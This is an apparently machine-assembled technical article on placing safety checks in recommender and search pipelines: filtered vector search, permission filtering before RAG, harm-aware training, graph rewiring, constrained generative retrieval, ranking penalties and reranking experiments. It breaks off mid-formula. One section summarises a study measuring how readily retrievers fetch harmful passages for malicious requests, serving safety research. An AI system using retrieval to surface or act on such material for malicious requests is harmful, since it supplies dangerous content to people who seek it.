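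A platform can enforce a label such as "never recommend" by leaving the item out of the index. It can't do this for a rule that depends on the viewer, because the same item must be present for one person and absent for another.

Separate indexes work for a few large groups, but two age bands in 200 countries would require 400 indexes, most with nearly the same content. *ACORN* (Patel, Kraft and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical search engine whose users can filter by any combination of 28 clinical areas, which gives about 268 million possible filters before adding dates. Block lists are harder still because almost every viewer has a different one.

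The usual solution is filtered search on a single shared index.

### Filtering first, during the search or afterwards

*Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (Iff, Brügger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways to restrict a search to items that meet a condition. Filtering first means finding every item that meets the condition and comparing each one with the query. If the collection has $n$ items and a fraction $s$ of them pass, this takes $sn$ comparisons and misses nothing. Filtering afterwards means fetching extra items with an ordinary search and discarding those that fail. To return $k$ results, it has to fetch about $k/s$ items, assuming that the passing items are spread evenly through the collection.

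The table gives both figures for ten results from 100 million items.

| Pass rate | Items compared when filtering first | Items fetched when filtering afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 million | 20 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 30,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1 million |

The two are equal when $sn = k/s$, or

$$s = \sqrt{k/n},$$

which is about 0.03% here. Below that pass rate, filtering first takes less work. In a collection of one million items, the crossover is at about 0.3%. These are rough guides, because a computer can scan a list faster per item than it can follow links through a graph.

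If 1% of items pass the check, independently of one another, about 46% of requests that fetch 1,000 items would return fewer than ten results. To fill the list 99% of the time, the search would need to fetch about 1,900. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how Milvus, an open-source vector database, avoids choosing a number in advance. Milvus fetches ten items and checks them, and if too few pass, it searches again for 20, then 40, doubling the number until enough pass. At a pass rate of 1%, it would typically stop at the eighth search and fetch 2,550 items across all eight.

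Items that pass the filter are often spread unevenly relative to the query, which Patel and colleagues call query correlation. Filtering after retrieval needs to fetch few extra items if the passing items lie close to the query, but it may have to go through nearly the whole collection if they lie far away. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) measures this correlation by comparing the pass rate among the query's nearest neighbours with the pass rate in the whole collection.

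The third method filters during the search. In a graph index, each item links to perhaps 32 others. The search starts at a fixed item, moves to whichever linked item is closest to the query, and repeats this until it stops getting closer. To filter, it follows only links to items that pass. But if only 1% of items pass, nearly three quarters of items would have no such link, and the search would soon get stuck.

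### Indexes that anticipate the filter

*Filtered-DiskANN* (Gollapudi, Karia and colleagues, 2023) keeps the search from getting stuck by using the labels when building the graph. Each label has its own starting item, and a search for that label visits only items that carry it. The builder also deletes links that look redundant to keep the graph small. It drops the link from item $a$ to item $b$ if $a$ also links to an item $c$ that is much closer to $b$, because the search can go through $c$ instead. Filtered-DiskANN also requires $c$ to carry every label that $a$ and $b$ share. Otherwise the deletion could cut the path for a search restricted to one of those labels.

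A second version builds a separate graph for each label, lays the graphs over one another and deletes redundant links. On two collections of advertisements, it answered about twice as many queries per second as the first version but took about three times as long to build. The first version can add new items one at a time. Gollapudi and colleagues left deletions for future work. This matters for safety labels because relabelling an item in this design means changing its links.

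One of their tests used 2.6 million texts from a company's internal documents, labelled by internal site. Both versions found at least 90% of the true nearest neighbours even for very rare labels, where the other methods were nearly 1,000 times slower or failed to reach useful accuracy. But the rarest labels covered only about 20 documents, few enough for a computer to compare them all with the query almost instantly, and the main charts don't include a method that does this.

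In a live test on a search engine's advertisements, late filtering hurt users most in regions with few ads. Each ad had a list of countries where it could appear, and the existing system removed ads for the wrong country after retrieval. Switching to Filtered-DiskANN raised clicks by 35% overall, by 26% in regions with 3 to 9% of the ads, and by 71% in regions with less than 1%. For users in small regions, the old system had mostly fetched ads meant for large regions and then removed them, which left few to show. A late safety filter could presumably do the same to viewers who are allowed to see only a small part of the collection.

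Filtered-DiskANN works with a few thousand labels and was tested on single-label conditions. ACORN accepts any condition, including ones nobody foresaw when building the index. Its main version collects many more links than an ordinary graph, so that enough remain after filtering. For the medical search engine, it started from 10,240 candidate links per item, compared with 128 in the ordinary graph. At a pass rate of 1.27%, about 130 of those links lead to items that pass, which gives the search roughly as many choices as an unfiltered graph would. ACORN then compresses the long lists of links at the bottom level of the graph, where most of the items are.

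On a million image descriptors with a pass rate of 8.3%, ACORN needed 611 comparisons to find 80% of the true neighbours. Filtering after the search needed 1,838, and an ideal index built for that one condition needed 398. In the medical collection, at a pass rate of 1.27%, filtering after the search answered less than a tenth as many queries per second as ACORN, and filtering before the search came closer to ACORN's speed. The largest gap, more than a thousandfold, was on 25 million images. But ACORN's index took 10.6 hours to build for those images, compared with 19 minutes for an ordinary graph. A lighter version took 12 minutes to build and was up to five times slower to search.

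Later benchmarks suggest that the best method depends on the pass rate. *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that an ordinary graph index from FAISS, a widely used search library, did best when more than half of the items passed. At low pass rates, scanning only the matching items worked well. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that methods that filter after searching tend to lose speed fastest as the pass rate falls. The index in *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) generally outperformed its rivals, but lost its lead on one dataset at very low pass rates.

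The surrounding software can matter as much as the index. Amanbayev and colleagues tested FAISS, Milvus and pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database. Milvus kept its recall steady by switching to an exact scan when few items passed the filter. pgvector often used an approximate search where an exact scan would have taken about as long and missed nothing.

A few methods are unsuitable for safety rules on their own. Iff and colleagues note that some indexes approximate the filter as well as the search. One of them, NHQ, increases the distance between an item and the query when their labels don't match, so an item that fails the filter can still appear if it is similar enough. This may be acceptable when a shopper filters by colour, but a system that has to keep adult videos off a child's account would need an exact check afterwards.

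### Safe-search settings for children

A safe-search setting turns the viewer's age into a filter condition. Filtering after retrieval can fail on particular queries even when most of the collection is suitable for children. Suppose 95% of all images are suitable, but only 1% of those closest to an ambiguous search term are. A system that assumes a 95% pass rate fetches 11 images to show 10, but on average only about 0.1 of them will be suitable. The child usually gets an empty page, even though there are suitable images a little further from the query. A system that filters before or during the search would find them, although they may match the query less well.

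An empty results page is safer than an unsuitable one, so an operator might accept it for plainly sexual searches. It is a worse outcome for a teenager who looks up a medical term or a question about puberty, and a classifier is likely to mistake harmless pages on these subjects for adult ones.

Age rules also have to cover posts from followed accounts, not just the recommendation index. Instagram tries to keep some posts about self-harm and eating disorders away from people under 16 even if they follow the account. It exempts posts that offer support or recovery, but these can use many of the same words as posts that dwell on the illness, so the filter needs more detail than a single "sensitive" label.

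### Document permissions in company search

A company's internal search must check whether the employee may open each document. Documents usually carry a list of the groups that may read them, and an employee may belong to several groups. Filtered-DiskANN handles this directly because its search can accept any item that shares at least one label with the query. Rules that require two conditions together, such as membership of the finance team and an office in Germany, are harder to handle. Gollapudi and colleagues suggest turning each such rule into its own label, which works if there are no more than a few thousand.

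The choice between early and late filtering has consequences here beyond speed. Suppose an employee may open 1% of a million documents. If the system filters afterwards, it fetches about 1,000 documents to find ten, and the employee has no right to see 990 of them. The final page may be correct, but the restricted documents have already passed through other parts of the software:

- A log that records retrieved titles or extracts for debugging now contains restricted text, and the engineers who read the log may not have permission to see it.
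- A cache that stores results by query alone may return the results of a director's search to a junior colleague who types the same words.
- In a RAG system, a check on the finished list of sources comes too late if the language model has already read the documents. Removing the link to a salary file does not remove the salaries from the answer.

Restricting the search to permitted documents keeps restricted text out of all these places, though the cache must still store results separately for each set of permissions. The extra computation is often small. In this example, filtering first takes 10,000 comparisons. With embeddings of 768 numbers, that is under eight million multiplications, which take a processor a few milliseconds at most. A company search engine would therefore need a good reason to check permissions after the search instead.

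Early filtering relies on the index's copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. If the index copies permissions every night, an employee who loses access to a document at noon can still find it all afternoon. The reverse mistake is less dangerous but more visible, as when someone joins a project and can't find its files until the next day. To catch documents the user should no longer see, the system can check the current permissions in the document store for the few documents it has selected. A RAG system has to do this before it passes the documents to the language model.

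## Building safety into the candidate generator

Filters on stored labels remove only the harmful items that a classifier has flagged. The candidate generator chooses from the remaining items based on what it learned from past clicks, likes and viewing time.

### How training on engagement can favour harm

*BACH* (2026) sets out the usual way to train a two-tower retriever. Each training example pairs a user with an item the user engaged with. Training raises the dot product for that pair relative to the dot products for a sample of other items, called negatives. A common form of the objective is

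$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v_+}}{e^{u\cdot v_+}+\sum_j e^{u\cdot v_j}},$$

where $u$ is the user's embedding, $v_+$ belongs to the item the user engaged with and each $v_j$ belongs to a negative. No term refers to harm. If 1% of the posts that people see are harmful and people click on them twice as often as on other posts, harmful posts make up about 2% of the positive examples, and the retriever learns to fetch them more often.

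The choice of negative examples in training affects which users are shown harmful posts. If a system draws negatives at random from the catalogue, a post that everyone clicks on gets a higher score for everyone. Many systems instead use the items from other users' examples as negatives. Popular posts then often appear as negatives, which cancels out much of the effect of their general popularity. A harmful post still gets a higher score for users whose history resembles that of the people who engaged with it. Those may be the users it can hurt most, such as someone who has already watched several videos about extreme dieting.

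X retrieves posts from accounts the user doesn't follow with a two-tower model that encodes the user's engagement history. Its ranker also predicts blocks and reports and lowers a post's score accordingly, but X's description of retrieval mentions only similarity.

Some towers receive only an item's identifier. The item's embedding then depends entirely on who engaged with it, so a documentary about a terrorist attack and a video praising the attack could get similar embeddings if they share an audience. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, gives a harmless example in which embeddings based only on behaviour matched a video about floral art with videos about painting. Such a model may still group harmful items together if the same people watch them, but its embedding of a new upload contains no useful information because nobody has engaged with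 the item yet.

Giving the tower text and images solves only part of the problem, because a model that can recognise violent footage will still fetch more of it if users engage with it. The same kind of embedding can also be used for moderation. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes how TikTok uses similarity search as a quick fix for new harmful trends.

*Integrity and Junkiness Failure Handling for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) examined Meta's search for groups, where human raters judged the results of 15,000 queries. About 70% of the bad results came from embedding retrieval. A quarter of its failures were misinformation, untrustworthy or offensive results, and the rest were irrelevant. However, embedding retrieval accounted for about 60% of usage, so these figures don't show that it was much worse than keyword matching.

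### Malicious search requests

A search retriever usually learns relevance to a query rather than engagement. For a malicious query, the most relevant passage may be the most harmful one. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured how often six retrievers find such passages. They had a language model write one harmful passage for each of 520 malicious requests and mixed these passages with Wikipedia text. The last column shows how often each retriever found a correct passage for ordinary questions from a standard test set.

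| Retriever | Matching harmful passage first | Matching harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Correct passage first, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0% | 34.4% | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Contriever | 50.2% | 71.9% | 90.8% | 40.6% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.4% | 81.9% | 99.0% | 50.9% |
| NV-Embed | 59.0% | 78.5% | 97.5% | 59.6% |
| Promptriever | 49.2% | 78.1% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
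| BGE-en-icl | 52.7% | 78.5% | 93.9% | 62.7% |

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models with safety training, but this training made little difference. An embedding model outputs a list of numbers, so it cannot refuse a request.

BehnamGhader and colleagues found that retrievers that do well on ordinary questions generally also do well on malicious ones. DPR is a partial exception, since it beat Contriever on the ordinary questions in the table but found far fewer harmful passages. They also tested Promptriever on more detailed requests, each meant to retrieve one of ten passages on the same subject, and it ranked the intended passage about third on average.

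These rates are probably higher than a real search engine's would be, because each harmful passage answered one request exactly and Wikipedia had few passages that matched as well. BehnamGhader and colleagues point out that retrievers may also favour machine-written text. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), which describes a later benchmark that uses public web pages, reports that language models can give harmful answers after retrieving pages on the topic, including pages that look harmless or promote safety. Removing harmful pages from the index would therefore not remove all of the risk.

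### Training with negative examples

An operator can make the training objective penalise harmful items by including labelled examples among the negatives, which lowers their scores for every user. Random sampling supplies too few of these examples, because at a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 random negatives contain about one harmful item. The item tower also needs content features to generalise to new items, because a tower that uses only identifiers learns mainly about the particular items in its training data.

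User feedback provides few reliable labels. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) studied about 7,600 users of a video service and found that 60% reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Reporting takes several taps, and many people may just skip a video they dislike. Skips are far more common than reports but hard to interpret. *CoNRec* (2026) points out that a lack of positive feedback usually means indifference, so reversing a model of what people like doesn't produce a model of what they dislike.

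A retriever has to search the whole collection, but if it learns only from items that users have seen, its training data comes from the small part that earlier stages selected. *Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (2021) describes a retriever that learned only from posts Twitter had shown and recommended posts in the wrong language to more than 75% of users. Safety filters could cause the same problem. If they work well, few harmful posts appear in the training data, so the retriever doesn't learn to avoid them. An operator would have to add examples of removed posts to the training data.

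Negative feedback improves recommendations. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) trained an internet radio recommender with real negative feedback instead of random negatives. Accuracy rose by 6% and training time fell by about 60%. TikTok used answers to user surveys, and after launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% (*USM*, 2024).

But dislike is a poor measure of harm. Someone who seeks out violent videos is unlikely to report them, so a model that learns from this person's feedback will keep fetching them. Labels from a harm classifier avoid this problem. None of the figures above measures how many candidates are harmful, so it's unclear how much such labels would help a retriever. Training also just lowers the scores of harmful items, so one can still become a candidate if it matches the user well enough.

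### Changing where candidates come from

Most pipelines merge candidates from several sources, and an operator can cap a source or switch it off without retraining a model. X, for example, uses one source for posts by accounts the user follows and others for posts by strangers.

Suppose one source supplies 600 candidates, 0.2% of them harmful, and another supplies 400, 2% of them harmful. Together they contain 9.2 harmful items. If the operator caps the second source at 100 items and takes 900 from the first, the total falls to 3.8. The cap removes six harmful items from the second source, along with 294 harmless ones. The hypothetical classifier from earlier sections would flag 7.2 harmful items and about four harmless ones among the original 400. A cap therefore makes most sense when no good classifier exists, for instance when a new kind of harm is spreading through one source.

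Wang and colleagues at Meta tried switching off embedding retrieval for some group searches and relying on text matching instead. For searches that named a person, a standard measure of relevance rose by 6.6% for the top result. The rate of searches with at least one unsuitable result in the first ten fell by only 0.65%. Removing known unsafe items from the index cut that rate by 10.8%, but relevance at the top fell by 1.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to source control, because they meant the switch-off to reduce irrelevant results, not harmful ones.

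### Rewiring recommendations

Some candidate sources store a fixed list of recommendations for each item, such as the videos to watch next. An operator can make these lists safer by replacing a few entries. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) presents Gamine, an algorithm for choosing which entries to replace.

They treat items as points in a graph and recommendations as links between them. A simulated user starts at an item, follows links at random, and stops after each item with probability $\alpha$. Each item $i$ has a harm cost $c_i$ from 0 to 1. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from item $i$ to item $j$, the matrix

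$$F = I + P + P^2 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1}$$

gives the expected number of visits to each item from each starting point. Total exposure is then

$$f = \mathbf{1}^T F c,$$

the expected harm added up over all starting points. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a walk covers 20 items on average.

An earlier method by Fabbri and colleagues counted only the steps a user needed to get from a harmful item to a harmless one, so a walk that kept alternating between the two looked safe. Gamine's measure counts every return to harmful content.

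Replacing the link from $i$ to $j$ with one from $i$ to $k$ reduces exposure by

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma\tau}{\rho}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the expected number of visits to $i$ times the probability of following the link, $\tau$ is how much more harm a walk from $j$ leads to than a walk from $k$, and $\rho$ corrects for walks that return to $i$. Suppose simulated users make 1,000 visits to $i$ and follow the link 19% of the time. If a walk from $j$ includes 12 harmful videos, a walk from $k$ includes 2, and $\rho$ is close to 1, the change prevents about 1,900 harmful views.

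Finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem remains NP-hard even if each item has only three recommendations and is either fully harmful or harmless. Coupette and colleagues (2023) also show that the lowest possible exposure is hard to approximate well, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to approximate.

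Coupette and colleagues prove that a greedy method, which repeatedly makes the best single change, achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in exposure if the graph has enough safe items. An item is safe if no chain of links leads from it to harm, and there must be at least as many safe items as there are links on any unsafe item. If the best 100 changes would cut exposure by 80%, 100 greedy changes would cut it by at least about 51%. The guarantee doesn't apply if the new recommendations must also stay relevant, and the proof doesn't cover some shortcuts that Gamine uses for speed.

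One test used 40,415 YouTube videos with five recommendations each. Changing 100 of the roughly 202,000 links halved total exposure while keeping each list at least 95% as relevant as before. So few changes were enough because a small number of popular videos receive a very large share of the links. A simpler rule, replacing the most harmful link on the most visited video, also worked well.

On news articles, 100 changes reduced exposure by about 30% at best. The links in this data connect articles with similar text and are spread more evenly, so each change affects fewer walks. Reliable and unreliable outlets also link to each other more often.

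The YouTube result is limited evidence of what a typical viewer sees. The dataset covers selected channels, and its harm labels apply to whole channels, such as those classed as "alt-right" or anti-feminist. The labels used in this test class 53% of the videos as harmful. Before any changes, about 42% of the videos on an average walk were harmful, so following recommendations led to less harm than picking videos at random would have. The simulation also assumes that walks are equally likely to start at any video. When Coupette and colleagues required 99% relevance, Gamine often replaced a harmful video with one that was just as harmful or worse, because the new one led to less harm later. A platform might find that hard to explain to its users.

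### Restricting what a generative retriever can output

A newer kind of retriever generates item identifiers, much as a language model generates words, instead of searching an index. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube controls such a retriever. Each video has a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes. To create it, the system finds the code whose stored embedding is closest to the video's, subtracts that embedding from the video's, and repeats with the remainder. The first code gives a rough category, and later codes add detail.

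If the system filters only after generation, the model may use its whole computing budget on items that the filter rejects. Constrained decoding applies the filter during generation. The system stores the permitted code sequences as a tree and, at each step, blocks any code that can't lead to a permitted item. Suppose only the sequences (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 3) are permitted. The model can't start with 2. If it starts with 3, the next code has to be 1, and the last has to be 2 or 3.

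Speed was the main obstacle, because following such a tree on an ordinary processor doubled the model's running time. Su and colleagues convert the tree into a compact table that AI chips can read quickly. Using the table adds 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the running time. In one use on YouTube, the table limits the model to 20 million recent videos.

YouTube's engineers built this to control freshness and product category. The same method could restrict the model's output to a list of videos eligible for recommendation, but the list would still depend on correct labels. Similar videos tend to share their first codes, so if a classifier catches nine of ten similar harmful videos, the tenth has less competition for a place in the results. Rules that depend on the viewer would presumably have the same problem as separate indexes, because the system builds each table in advance.

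### One model in place of the cascade

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced both retrieval and ranking at Kuaishou with a single generative model. According to the company's later *OneRec Technical Report*, the model reads a summary of the user's history and generates three codes for each video. It produces 512 videos per request, and a separate reward model can then choose among them by predicting how much the user will like each one.

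OneRec's running costs are 10.6% of the old pipeline's. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) attributes this to stages no longer having to pass data to one another. Time spent in the company's two apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, partly because OneRec took over requests that the old system had answered from a cache. Compared with a version of the old system with no cache, the gains were 0.20% and 0.55%. Without the reward model's selection, time spent hardly changed and likes fell by 2% or more, so the system still benefited from a step much like ranking.

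Similar designs have since spread. *OneMall* (2026) describes one for Kuaishou's online shopping, *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) cites versions for live streams and advertising, and *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes one for ads on Douyin, another Chinese video app.

The table shows where an operator can place checks in each design.

| Place for a check | Cascade | Single generative model |
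|---|---|---|
| Eligibility labels | Filter on the index | List of permitted code sequences |
| Caps on candidate sources | One cap per source | None, because one model supplies every item |
| Between retrieval and ranking | Filter on the candidates | None |
| Scoring | Penalty in the ranking formula | Lower reward in training, or a penalty when the reward model selects |
| Final filter | Filter on the selected items | Filter on the selected items |

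Kuaishou's engineers found that they still needed filtering. Without it, OneRec showed significantly more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. The engineers changed the training so that whenever the share of such videos exceeded a set limit, the system multiplied their reward by a factor below 1. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, with no loss of viewing time. If these videos had made up 20% of views, they would still make up about 18%, so the method works more like a demotion than a hard filter. The example also concerns low quality rather than harm.

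Penalizing unwanted outputs in training can also make a model generate invalid ones. When Kuaishou's engineers trained their model to avoid low-reward videos, more than half of the code sequences it generated no longer matched any real video. Adding a reward for valid sequences raised the share that matched to 95%. Training a model to avoid harmful videos could cause the same problem, although constrained decoding would prevent it.

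A change to the reward also takes effect only after more training. If Kuaishou needs to withdraw a video immediately, it has to block the video's codes or remove the video after generation.

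## Lowering harmful items in ranking and reranking

Some harmful items still reach the ranker, either because a classifier missed them or because the platform allows them but would rather not promote them. An operator can move these items down by lowering their scores or by reordering the list afterwards.

### Adding a penalty to the usual score

X's ranker computes a weighted sum of about sixty predictions for each post and viewer. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X released in August 2026, the weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. Social Media Today lists the negative weights: −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −31 for a block.

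According to the guide, the weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score at all. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The demotion formula from the first section, $s - \lambda h$, subtracts a harm penalty from this engagement score. Here $h$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an item is harmful, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a page has room for three of the following five items.

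| Item | Engagement score | Chance of harm | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 60% | 0.650 |
| B | 0.50 | 2% | 0.490 |
| C | 0.45 | 5% | 0.425 |
| D | 0.40 | 30% | 0.250 |
| E | 0.35 | 1% | 0.345 |

Item A loses almost a third of its score but still ranks first because it is so engaging. The page shows A, B and C, and on average 0.67 of these items are harmful. Only D and E swap places, and neither is on the page.

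Raising $\lambda$ to about 1.02 would push A off the page. But if A's engagement score were 1.5, $\lambda$ would need to be nearly 2. The operator must choose $\lambda$ before knowing how engaging the next harmful item will be.

### Capping the harm in the whole list

The operator can instead limit the total expected harm in the list. For a list $L$, the system then solves

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i \in L} s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in L} h_i \le H,$$

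where $H$ is the average number of harmful items that the operator will accept on a page. With $H = 0.2$, no list can include A, whose 60% exceeds the cap on its own, or D. That leaves B, C and E, with 0.08 harmful items on average. The total engagement score falls from 1.90 to 1.30.

A would stay off the page no matter how engaging it was. The cap effectively sets $\lambda$ separately for each request, just high enough to meet the cap.

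Caps have their own problems:

- They need well-calibrated estimates. If the classifier gave A a 10% chance of harm instead of 60%, A would be back on the page.
- Small risks add up. Three items with a 7% chance of harm each would break the cap, although there's an 80% chance that all three are harmless.
- Some requests have no full list that meets the cap, so the system has to show a shorter page or relax the limit.
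- A cap on each page doesn't limit what a person sees in a day. Someone who loads 30 pages could still see six harmful items.

Both methods can also account for position by multiplying each item's harm by the chance that the viewer scrolls far enough to see it.

### Why predicted reports and blocks are a weak stand-in for harm

For an operator without a good harm classifier, the negative terms in the engagement score are a poor substitute. X describes them as pushing down content that the user "would likely dislike", and dislike is as poor a measure of harm in ranking as it is in training a retriever.

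X's scoring formula can demote a harmful post more for viewers who are probably in less danger from it. Suppose a post promotes extreme fasting, and two viewers each have a 10% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying. With X's weights, these two terms add up to 0.15. The first viewer has a 0.1% chance of reporting the post, which subtracts 0.234 and makes the total negative, so X's code places it below every post with a positive score. The second viewer already follows several fasting accounts and has only a 0.01% chance of reporting it, so the penalty is 0.023 and the post keeps most of its score.

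In a 2023 analysis of Twitter's formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback, because users could improve their feeds by showing the system what they didn't want. This is a good argument for user control, but a weaker one for safety.

People also block and report accounts because they disagree with them. A ranker that learns from these actions could lower a civil post by a political opponent and leave an abusive post by an ally where it was. None of the studies below tested this directly, but one found a similar pattern when users said outright what they wanted to see.

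### What engagement ranking favours

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two timelines for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in a random order, without knowing which timeline each came from.

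Tweets from the engagement timeline expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17). They rated the engagement timeline slightly higher overall, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the other timeline.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study of 715 X users with a similar result. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach their recommended feed than posts that matched those values.

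One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli's team simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. The new timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

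Many tweets had the same rating, and the first simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the user's own side didn't rise. A separate measure of hostility therefore reduced hostile content in a way that ranking by users' wishes alone didn't. The simulation chose from only 20 tweets per user, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

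### Moving hostile posts down in real feeds

Simulated timelines can't show how people react to a reranked feed over several days. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X without the company's help. *Science* later published the study as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

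Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. In one experiment, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The control groups saw their normal feeds.

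The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and the first three days served as a baseline. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in the first experiment.

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, in degrees out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
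| Anger while using the feed, in points out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, in points out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That is a large change for one week, but the 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

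The preprint reports no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but the study may have been too small to detect one. The repost rate was 0.46% when hostile posts were moved down, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and a gap of that size could be real even though the study couldn't distinguish it from chance. Among political posts, hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones, which suggests that moving them down might not reduce engagement much.

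A larger and longer experiment found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankers, which changed their feeds on three platforms for six months. On average, the rankers reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported more negative experiences on social media, and the rankers had no effect on well-being. An operator should therefore measure a reranker's effect on users directly, because a drop in harmful posts doesn't guarantee that people feel better.

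### Reranking with a language model

The X experiment used a language model to score each post separately. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) instead had a model compare items in pairs. For each pair, the model either picks the more harmful item, which gains a point, or answers that neither is harmful. The system then ranks the items from fewest points to most.

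They built 100 lists of 20 YouTube videos at each of five levels of harm and gave the model only the videos' text. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with two existing classifiers, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. It shows the average position of the first harmful video, calculated from the paper's results. The last row shows where the first harmful video would be if all the harmful ones were at the end.

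| Order of the list | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Perspective | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 9.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no definition of harm | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples of harm | 11.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Perfect | 19 | 15 | 11 |

The language model did better than both classifiers, but in lists with 30% harmful videos, someone who watched from the top would still typically reach a harmful one at about the fifth video.

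The paper also gives figures for the share of harmless videos among the first five, but they match the share of *harmful* videos that fall outside the first five. If 10% of a randomly ordered list is harmful, about 90% of the first five videos should be harmless, but the paper's figure is 70.5%. If the figures are read this way, the share of harmful videos outside the first five rose from 73% to 87% in lists where 30% of the videos were harmful.

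The comparison also somewhat favours the language model, because the researchers' definition of harm includes clickbait, gambling and "addictive" videos about games, whereas Perspective measures how toxic a comment is. All the methods ranked posts almost perfectly on a set labelled only for hate speech. Perspective did much better than the language model on a set of toxic comments, although its developers may have trained it on those comments.

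Comparing pairs takes many more model calls than scoring items one by one. A list of 20 has 190 pairs, and Oak and colleagues ask about each pair in both orders, so one list takes 380 calls. A list of 100 would take 9,900, far too many for a request that has to finish in half a second. Smaller models need less computing power, but when given examples of harm, Mistral 7B did only slightly better than OpenAI's moderation tool, and Llama 2 13B did worse. All three language models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The test didn't measure relevance, so it's unclear how much users would like the reordered lists.

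### Adjusting the penalty for a vulnerable user

The same film can be harmless for most viewers and dangerous for someone who is thinking about suicide. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, present RankAid, a reranker whose penalty grows with the user's vulnerability. It scores each item as

$$\max(0,\; r - \alpha v\rho + \beta v\tau).$$

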